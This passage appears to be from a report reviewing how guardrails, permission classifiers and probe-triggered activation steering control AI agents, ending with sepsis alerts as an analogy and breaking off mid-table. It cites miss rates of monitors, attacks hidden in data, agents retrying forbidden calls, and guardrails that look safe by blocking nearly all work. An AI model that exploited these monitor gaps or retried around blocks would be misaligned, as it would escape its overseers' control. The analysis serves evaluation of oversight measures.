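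What an agent does after a block depends partly on how much it is told about it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for customer-service agents in a formal language, so that a program could determine exactly whether a tool call broke them. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: with no guardrail, with a guardrail that reported only that the call had not run, and with a guardrail that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

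| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents that were told why a call was blocked repeated blocked calls less often, and more of them found a permitted way to act (p = 0.02). Their 2-point advantage in completed tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.13). More than 90% of denied actions never went ahead, which is partly the correct outcome, because some actions, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, cannot be revised into permitted ones.

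The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks when denials came with explanations and 75.9% when they didn't. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, but in 35 of those, the run with explanations contained no denial, so the explanations can't have caused the failure. Those 35 failures must come from variation between runs.

Some agents keep making forbidden requests after being blocked. In a small test of coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) recorded forbidden attempts in only 5 of 90 steps, but those steps produced 11 separate requests, all of which were blocked.

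### Judging single actions and protecting whole runs

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the same guardrails on isolated actions and in live use. People labelled each of 324 actions by desktop computer agents as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 79.9% of the labels.

The guardrail then checked an agent's actions on 45 tasks, each with an added hazard. In one task, the user wants to delete their YouTube history, but the quickest method also deletes the browser's history for every other site. The agent could revise a blocked action twice before the run ended. The published percentages imply these counts.

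| | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guardrail | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| With the guardrail | 28 | 15 | 2 |

With the guardrail, one unsafe run became a safe success, another unsafe run stopped, and a run that had been safe also stopped. Each task was run only once per condition, so changes this small could be due to chance, but they are little evidence that a guardrail with 79.9% accuracy protected the user.

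The make-up of the offline test explains much of the gap. Only 58 of its 324 examples came from tasks with an added hazard, and the guardrail labelled half of those correctly. It labelled every action from ordinary runs correctly, so its overall accuracy came mostly from cases unlike those in the live test.

### Advice and enforcement

Zhao and colleagues studied guardrails in which, before an action runs, a language model predicts its consequences and whether it will break a safety rule. In one setting, the agent acts without predictions. In the advisory setting, the agent can request a prediction and is free to ignore it. In the enforced setting, the guardrail checks every eligible action, blocks those it predicts to be too risky, and sends the agent the reasons so that the agent can revise its action.

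Four agents worked on digital office tasks from the benchmark HarnessAudit and simulated household tasks from IS-Bench. By default, the same model acted as agent and predictor. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household results are percentages of runs.

| Agent | Setting | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: finished safely | Household: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
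| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 | 77.6 |
| | Advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 | 77.6 |
| | Enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4 | 96.2 |
| | Advisory | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0 | 96.8 |
| | Enforced | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3 | 98.7 |
| | Advisory | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9 | 96.6 |
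| | Enforced | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 | 97.5 |
| | Advisory | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 | 95.0 |
| | Enforced | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 | 94.0 |

Enforcement raised the digital safety score of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion hardly changed for Gemini and fell by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GPT and 8.4 for GLM. In the household tasks, the share of runs that finished safely rose by 12.6 points for Gemini but fell for the other three.

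The digital safety score deducts penalties when an agent breaks limits on tools, resources or information, so an agent can score well without finishing any task. But the household measure counts a run only if the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks. By this stricter measure, enforcement helped one agent in four.

Enforcement also used far more computation. Average use rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per digital task (6.3 times) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2 times). Repeated predictions and revisions add to these totals.

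In the digital tasks, agents in the advisory setting asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of these requests, but the share of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. A guardrail that often changes an agent's behaviour may do little to make it safer.

Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, but their data give some idea of the noise. GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for a prediction in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower in the advisory setting than with no prediction. That drop must be due to either chance or the offer of a prediction tool. The paper also gives three baselines for Qwen on the digital tasks, with safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Given that spread, Gemini's gain of 2.7 points on the digital tasks is unconvincing, while gains of 8 to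 10 points are harder to dismiss.

### Sham feedback

A sham alarm is random, reversed or empty of content, and shows whether the monitor's information matters. Zhao and colleagues altered the enforced guardrail's feedback on the digital tasks in five ways:

1. Empty feedback removed the explanation and the advice.
2. Irrelevant feedback replaced the explanation with an unrelated statement, for example that the workspace contains several folders.
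3. Corrupt feedback garbled the key words.
4. Filler replaced the explanation with uninformative text of about the same length.
5. Full inversion reversed the prediction, so that the guardrail let predicted violations through and blocked actions that it had predicted to be safe.

Qwen's safety score was 88.6 with irrelevant feedback, 85.1 with genuine feedback, and 76.8 with no guardrail. The safety gain therefore didn't depend on Qwen reading why an action was dangerous. But completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9, which suggests the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its work after a block.

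This sham was only partial, because the first four versions kept the guardrail's original judgements of which actions were risky and changed only the message. The results therefore don't show that blocking arbitrary actions would have had the same effect. Testing that would require blocking actions at random at the same rate, much as Vasudev and colleagues did with their critic.

The effect also varied between agents. Replacing genuine feedback with empty, irrelevant or corrupt feedback raised GLM's safety score and lowered its completion score, but lowered both scores for Gemini.

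The next table shows the results of reversing the prediction and of replacing it with evidence from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where the guardrail tried the action. Each cell gives safety, then completion.

| Guardrail | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Genuine prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
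| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox evidence | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed guardrail had the best safety score for every agent in the table. Most actions in an office task are harmless, so it presumably blocked most of what the agents tried to do, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. An operator who chose a guardrail by safety score alone would therefore pick the deliberately wrong one. The decoy monitors in the robot experiments exposed weak measures in the same way.

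Reporting task completion alongside safety shows when a guardrail scores well on safety by keeping the agent from doing its work, but the operator must still decide how to weigh the two. Counting the runs that complete the task safely avoids rewarding inaction. Comparing each guardrail with an agent that refuses every task would also help, since that agent's safety score comes entirely from inaction.

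The sandbox results suggest that accurate information can help. Compared with genuine predictions, sandbox evidence raised Gemini's safety by 10.2 points and its completion by 1.5, but it did not improve safety for Qwen or GLM. The sandbox tested one action at a time, so an agent could pass every check and still break a rule through something the checks didn't cover.

### Repairing instead of refusing

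A guardrail cannot always stop an agent, and stopping may be unsafe even when it is possible. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) had language models steer a simulated car past obstacles at constant speed. One guardrail ended the simulation whenever it predicted that the next move would cause a crash. It had the lowest crash rate of the guardrails tested, but the cars it guarded reached the goal no more often than unguarded cars. A real car would keep moving after the model refused to steer it.

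Adding a capable backup driver to this monitor hardly helped. The backup reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start, but the monitor looked only one move ahead and often called on the backup after a crash had become unavoidable. As with the robots, the alarm was useful only if it came while the available response could still work. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, jointly learned when to intervene and how to steer, and it had the highest success rate with all the driving models.

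ReGuard also gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, who reached the goal in 64.2% of runs with the advice and 44.9% without it. For a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. In these runs, a controller with full knowledge of the simulation supplied ReGuard with the correct move, so the experiment mainly tested whether ReGuard's advice could persuade the driver.

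Revising a written answer to pass a safety check can make it less useful. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their company's product on 426 answers that had scored below the product's threshold for responsible AI. Each method had up to three attempts. A separate language model rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original answers averaged 4.70.

| Response to a failed answer | Answers that then passed | Usefulness |
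|---|---|---|
| Discard it and try again | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Ask the same model to revise it, with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a safety-tuned model rewrite it | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The product's evaluator was used both to guide the revisions and to determine whether they passed, so the 96.9% partly measures how well the rewriting model met that evaluator's criteria. The fall in usefulness depends less on that evaluator.

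Verma and colleagues found much less difference between repairing and blocking when agents called tools. Across four models, unsafe calls fell from 10.6% with no guardrail to 7.7% with blocking, and to 7.1% when the agent also received help revising its plan. The difference between 7.7% and 7.1% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). The paper reports task completion as about 70% to 71% in its text and 34% to 38% in a figure, with little variation across the three conditions in either case. Blocking therefore brought most of the improvement here, with no measurable loss of completed tasks.

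Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for a permitted version of each blocked call. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, usually within 2 milliseconds. A typical repair sent a refund to the order's original payment method. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and the task succeeded in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is weak evidence that repair helps, because agents able to find the correction were probably doing better anyway. The search ran only after the tasks had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown.

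### Permission checks in coding agents

Asking the user for permission each time a coding agent tries to run a risky command works poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks switched off. Needless interruptions can reduce safety by teaching people to stop reading the requests or to turn off the checks. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model make many of these decisions.

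Anthropic's check has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

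The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one, it treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

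Even if only 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, a session with 100 of them has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming errors are independent. Anthropic therefore gives Claude the reason for each block, tells it to look for a safer path without working around the block, and lets it continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the run if nobody is there. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to one retry, but doesn't report how often Claude recovers.

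OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for the company's agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI tells the agent to do one or the other.

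Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, but the sample doesn't show whether the seven denials were right, whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm, or whether the finished work was as good. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases, where the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks hidden in data that the agent read. They measured usability by how often the reviewer approved actions that users had approved, which is a weak test if users approve nearly everything. They also warn that the system is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

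Anthropic compared its classifier with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Each tester saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence that the classifier detects obvious dangers better than people who are clicking through prompts, although the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

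Evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so cautious users or simpler projects may account for some of the gap. The comparison could also be misleading if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. They might also flag sessions in which the classifier prevented every harmful action, which would lower the rate for the classifier.

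In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs measured how often attacks on agents succeeded. Instructions hidden in web pages and other data succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on, but the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09% without it. The models' own resistance therefore explains almost all of the perfect score. Anthropic's account omits how many of the users' own tasks the agents completed.

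### Selective labels

When a guardrail blocks an action, the log can't show what that action would have done. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are observed only for the actions that were allowed.

Suppose a guardrail blocks 100 of 10,000 actions, and 20 of the allowed ones cause harm. The log doesn't show whether the guardrail is excellent or poor.

| Blocked actions that would have caused harm | Share of all harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
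|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 |
| 5 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 95 |

Treating every block as a prevented harm can greatly exaggerate the benefit. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, the guardrail with bare denials blocked 983 calls. In unguarded runs of the same tasks, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. Many blocked calls were repeated attempts, requests for information or calls to tools the agent didn't have, so letting them through would have changed nothing.

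Collections of known dangerous actions are selective too. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may miss more often. Its miss rate depends on which cases are chosen. In a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, the same system missed 81% of dangerous actions, according to the summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the only source used here for that test.

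Training a new classifier on the log can make the problem worse. If the old guardrail blocks every command of a certain kind, the log contains no outcomes for those commands, so the new classifier can only copy the old decision.

### Silent running, sandboxes and random release

A guardrail run silently scores every action but blocks none, so the operator sees the outcomes of the actions it would have stopped. Recorded runs can serve the same purpose. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks whether each detail of a proposed tool call can be traced to the user's request or to earlier results. On recorded office tasks, it would have intervened in 13.0% of the runs that had succeeded, compared with 31.2% for a language model simply asked to judge each call. It also missed 18.7% of the calls that departed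 from the user's wishes, while the language model missed 32.4%.

The 13.0% is a false-alarm rate, not a disruption rate, because some of those agents would have recovered after a block. Silent running can't show how many, since it never blocks an action. It also lets dangerous actions run. An operator can avoid that by running a new guardrail silently behind the existing one, but the outcomes of the actions that the existing guardrail blocks would still be unknown.

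A sandbox can fill part of this gap by letting the operator run the blocked action and look at the result. This works well for deleted files and changed settings, but badly for harm that depends on how people react or appears many steps later. To measure the block's effect on the whole task, the operator would need prefix branching.

Random release allows a small, randomly chosen share of blocked actions to run in the real system. Comparing those runs with runs where the action stayed blocked gives the intervention effect for such actions, including everything the agent does after a block. The operator should decide at random once for each action and apply the same decision to every retry. If each attempt had a separate 10% chance of release, an agent that tried up to three times would have the action released about 27% of the time.

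If an operator releases 20 blocked actions and none does harm, the true share of harmful actions among those blocked could still be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. After 200 harmless releases, that limit falls to about 1.5%. The result applies only to the kind of action released. A classifier that is usually wrong to block changes to test files may still be right to block the deletion of a customer database. Of these two actions, only the test-file change is suitable for random release.

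## Steering a model when a probe fires

Guardrails act on an action that an agent has already proposed. A developer with access to a model's internals can intervene earlier, while the model is still producing the action or answer. For every token, each layer of a language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, which together form the token's hidden state at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property from a hidden state, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Activation steering changes the hidden state to make a behaviour more or less likely. Unlike a warning message, it adds no text to the conversation.

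Most probes and steering methods use a single direction w, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state h. The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results to get a score. Steering replaces h with h + a × w, where a sets the strength. A common choice for w is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state in examples with the target property minus the average in examples without it. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. When Gao recorded one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, the delay for a single request was too small to measure.

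*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2024) proposed an early system that used activations to switch steering on. Earlier methods that steered a model towards refusal could make it refuse everything. Lee et al. added a condition vector and applied the refusal vector only when the hidden state matched the condition closely enough. A developer could then make a model refuse requests about hate speech and answer other requests normally. The results depended heavily on settings such as the threshold for a match, and a flawed refusal vector could fail even when the system detected the condition correctly.

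*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several successors, including SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to switch refusal on, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength. The system in *Steering When Necessary* (2025) also goes back several tokens when a classifier's score passes a threshold, then generates them again with steering. One version uses the probe's weights as the steering vector, which is convenient but assumes that the direction that best detects a behaviour is also good at changing it.

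### Detecting a property and changing it

A probe may detect something that accompanies a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Some monitors for coding agents, for example, mainly detected hard issues. Similarly, a probe for wrong answers might only detect the names of obscure people. Steering against the probe's direction might then make the model treat a name as familiar, but it wouldn't supply the missing fact.

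The best directions for detection and steering can differ even when the probe detects the behaviour itself. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, u = y + n and v = n, where y is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it isn't, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Using u alone as the score gives an AUC of 0.76. Subtracting v removes the noise, so a probe with the direction (1, −1) has an AUC of 1. But if only u affects the behaviour, the best steering direction is (1, 0), which is also the mean difference. Steering along (1, −1) changes v as much as u, which does nothing for the behaviour and may disturb something else.

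In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on both detection and steering. They used a language model to write texts that did or didn't involve each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For detection, a method had to tell these texts apart. For steering, it had to make one of two small models, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

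| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Of the nine methods tested on both tasks, it ranked second for detection and eighth for steering. The rank correlation between detection and steering was about 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine methods. The last two rows show the effect of using AUC to choose a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Picking the feature with the best AUC on the training examples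 greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

The models were small, and most of the concepts were simple. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes the poor ranking of sparse autoencoders, though a higher ranking for them wouldn't change the gap between the probe and the mean difference.

One direction might also look better simply because it pushes the model harder. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with this by choosing strengths that changed a model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They compared a range of directions given by

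w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference,

where Σ describes how hidden states vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the two-number example, this gives the direction (1 + λ, −1), which moves from the best probe towards the mean difference as λ grows.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering along the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the models' preference for true answers. For sentiment, a direction at or near the best probe had 76% to 100% of the mean difference's effect. This fell to between 22% and 54% when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

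Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared mean differences with logistic-regression probes in one 8-billion-parameter model. For deception and high-stakes situations, the probes were better at detection and the mean differences were better at steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. They attribute the reversal partly to the data. Developers therefore have to test how well a direction steers, whatever its detection score (AUC).

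### Four policies to compare

A good probe and a good steering vector can work badly together, because the probe may fire on cases that the vector can't fix. A fair test compares four policies with the same vector and strength: never steering, always steering, steering when the probe fires, and steering at random, as often as the probe fires.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Steering turns 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct answers into "I don't know". The probe fires on 80 wrong answers and 120 correct ones, or 20% of all questions.

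| Policy | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always steer | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| Steer at random on 20% of questions | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| Steer when the probe fires | 32 | 12 | +20 |

Compared only with constant steering, steering when the probe fires would seem to gain 70 answers, but random steering, which uses no information about the questions, would seem to gain 40.

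Weaker constant steering is another useful comparison because it also reduces damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses the steering strength under a limit on lost capability, then tests it on separate data. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others, so damage can also appear in unexpected places.

A test of steering should include ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) replayed conversations in which models had behaved harmfully, such as by encouraging delusions or suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could drift from the model's usual persona reduced the harmful behaviour. But these conversations were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how the same limit affects ordinary ones.

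### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also used a probe to decide when to steer. They asked their three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, each model gave one main answer and five further samples. Before the model answered, the probe predicted whether none of the six answers would be correct, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between questions that got no correct answer and questions that got at least one.

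Constant steering changed 44%, 30% and 18% of uncertain errors to "I don't know" in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. An error counted as uncertain if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of five samples. A random vector with the same side effect on neutral text changed only 7%, 9% and 1% of these errors. Steering also changed only 5%, 4% and 2% of confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four samples. Whether steering helped therefore depended on how consistently the model repeated its answer, which a label of right or wrong doesn't record.

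The next table compares constant steering with steering triggered by either the probe or entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer, and computing it requires no access to hidden states. The table shows how many answers became "I don't know", with counts inferred from the published percentages.

| Policy | Llama: uncertain errors / correct answers | Qwen: uncertain errors / correct answers | Gemma: uncertain errors / correct answers |
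|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer | 80 / 63 | 37 / 14 | 60 / 5 |
| Steer when the probe fires | 52 / 21 | 31 / 4 | 57 / 4 |
| Steer when entropy is high | 72 / 29 | 28 / 6 | 59 / 4 |
| Always steer, but more weakly | 45 / 21 | 15 / 4 | 49 / 4 |

Weaker constant steering lost as many correct answers as probe-triggered steering but removed fewer errors, especially in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test random timing, but its expected result can be calculated from the first row because the questions are independent. Steering a random third of Llama's questions would lose 21 correct answers and remove about 27 uncertain errors, compared with 52 for the probe. Random steering in Qwen would remove about 11 errors for the same loss of 4 correct answers, compared with 31 for the probe. The probe's information clearly mattered in these two models. Constant steering lost so few correct answers in Gemma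 that using the probe could save almost none.

Entropy was nearly as good a trigger as the probe, although the probe was better at identifying questions with no correct answer among the six. In Llama, the entropy trigger removed 20 more uncertain errors than the probe and lost 8 more correct answers. In Qwen, the probe removed more uncertain errors and lost fewer correct answers, but the differences were only two or three questions.

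Steering made the models express ignorance more often but didn't help them produce the right answer. When a model's main answer was wrong but one of its sampled answers was right, steering corrected the main answer in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases. Steering with the random vector corrected it in 6%, 6% and 9%.

### Switching steering off

A probe can also protect useful behaviour by switching steering off. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to spend less time rechecking its work. Adding a steering vector at paragraph breaks cut the tokens used on school mathematics by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On harder problems, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, perhaps because the model skipped some checks it needed.

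Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to begin a useful check, one that would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probe's AUC was 0.84. When it fired, the system left that paragraph break and the next three unsteered. A comparison version skipped blocks of the same length at random. Both versions left about 28% of breaks unsteered. The table gives the average number of checks in a sample of 200 runs per policy. A redundant check is one that started with a correct answer and left it unchanged.

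| When the system steered | Useful checks per run | Redundant checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| Always | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Always, except at random breaks | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Always, except when the probe fired | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The probe preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for random skipping, and accuracy was no better (86.75% against 87.75%). The 95% interval for the accuracy difference runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points, so a small benefit is still possible.

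The low base rate explains much of this result, since only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came just before a useful check. On unsteered runs, the probe fired at 10% of breaks and fired before 36.6% of the useful checks, far more than the 10% expected by chance. But fewer than 2% of its alarms were correct (0.5% × 36.6% / 10%).

### Choosing the threshold

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that steering only when their probe fired should keep at least 80% of constant steering's benefit on uncertain errors and cause at most half of its losses. In Llama, a strict threshold kept 61% of the benefit with 22% of the losses, and a loose one kept 91% of the benefit with 63% of the losses. No threshold they tried met both requirements in Llama or Gemma, but several did in Qwen.

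Training a probe for the range of false-alarm rates that an operator can accept may help more than maximising its AUC. Gao tried this with a probe that predicted, before Llama-3.2-3B began to answer, whether it would refuse a request. The new training objective counted only the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates up to 10%, so it rewarded separating refusals from the highest-scoring ordinary requests and ignored the order of the rest.

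| Training objective | AUC | Detection rate at the 10% setting | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rates up to 10% only | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The rates imply 16 more detections out of 491 and 10 fewer false alarms out of 493. But a variant for the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results, so the comparison was exploratory and is weak evidence that this objective would improve another probe. Gao also didn't act on the alarms, so the effect on the model's answers is unknown.

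As with the robot monitors, a threshold may behave differently on new cases. In Gao's test of agents facing hidden instructions, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur about 0.2% of the time if the new cases resembled those used to set the threshold. Steering can also change how often a probe fires, because it changes the text and activations the probe later receives. Vitenko's probe fired at 10% of breaks in unsteered runs and at 12.1% with steering.

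## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In adults, each hour of delay in giving antibiotics is associated with a 4% to 7% higher risk of death, which is the main reason to think an early alert could save lives. But the early signs are vague and have many other causes, so hospitals use software that monitors patients' records for these signs.

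A sepsis alert affects a patient only through the nurse or doctor who reads it, whereas a probe can steer a language model automatically. The nurse or doctor may examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or ignore the alert. Their response can also do harm, because unnecessary antibiotics have side effects and time spent on one patient is taken from others.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals use its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The counts below are calculated from the published figures for an alert threshold of 6.

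| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a 17% false-alarm rate. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Many of the correct alerts could add little to patients' care. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183, or 2.6% of all patients with an alert, were treated late. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients whose sepsis the model missed also received timely antibiotics. These figures show how much the alert could have helped, but not whether it would have changed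 anyone's treatment.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It still found that staff received many alerts, few of which were correct.

The new version's AUC also depends on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied two methods to the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before any sepsis began, which gave an AUC of 0.86. Counting every prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62 and lowered the share of correct alerts from 14.5% to 4%. A doctor sees the scores one at a time and can't know which will be the highest, so the AUC of 0.86 exaggerates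 how informative a single score is.

### TREWS and the doctors who confirmed its alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, marks patients in the medical record without interrupting the doctor. The doctor can open the alert, see the reasons for it and record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Over two years at five US hospitals, TREWS flagged 6.7% of patient visits. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis.

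Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at those hospitals in 2022. Azamfirei and colleagues report that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it.

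Nobody randomised which alerts staff confirmed promptly. Doctors were more likely to dismiss a sepsis patient's alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or had another severe illness, or if it was evening or night. Any of these circumstances could affect survival, whatever the doctor did about the alert. In the following invented example, prompt confirmation has no effect.

| | Deaths with prompt confirmation | Deaths without it |
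|---|---|---|
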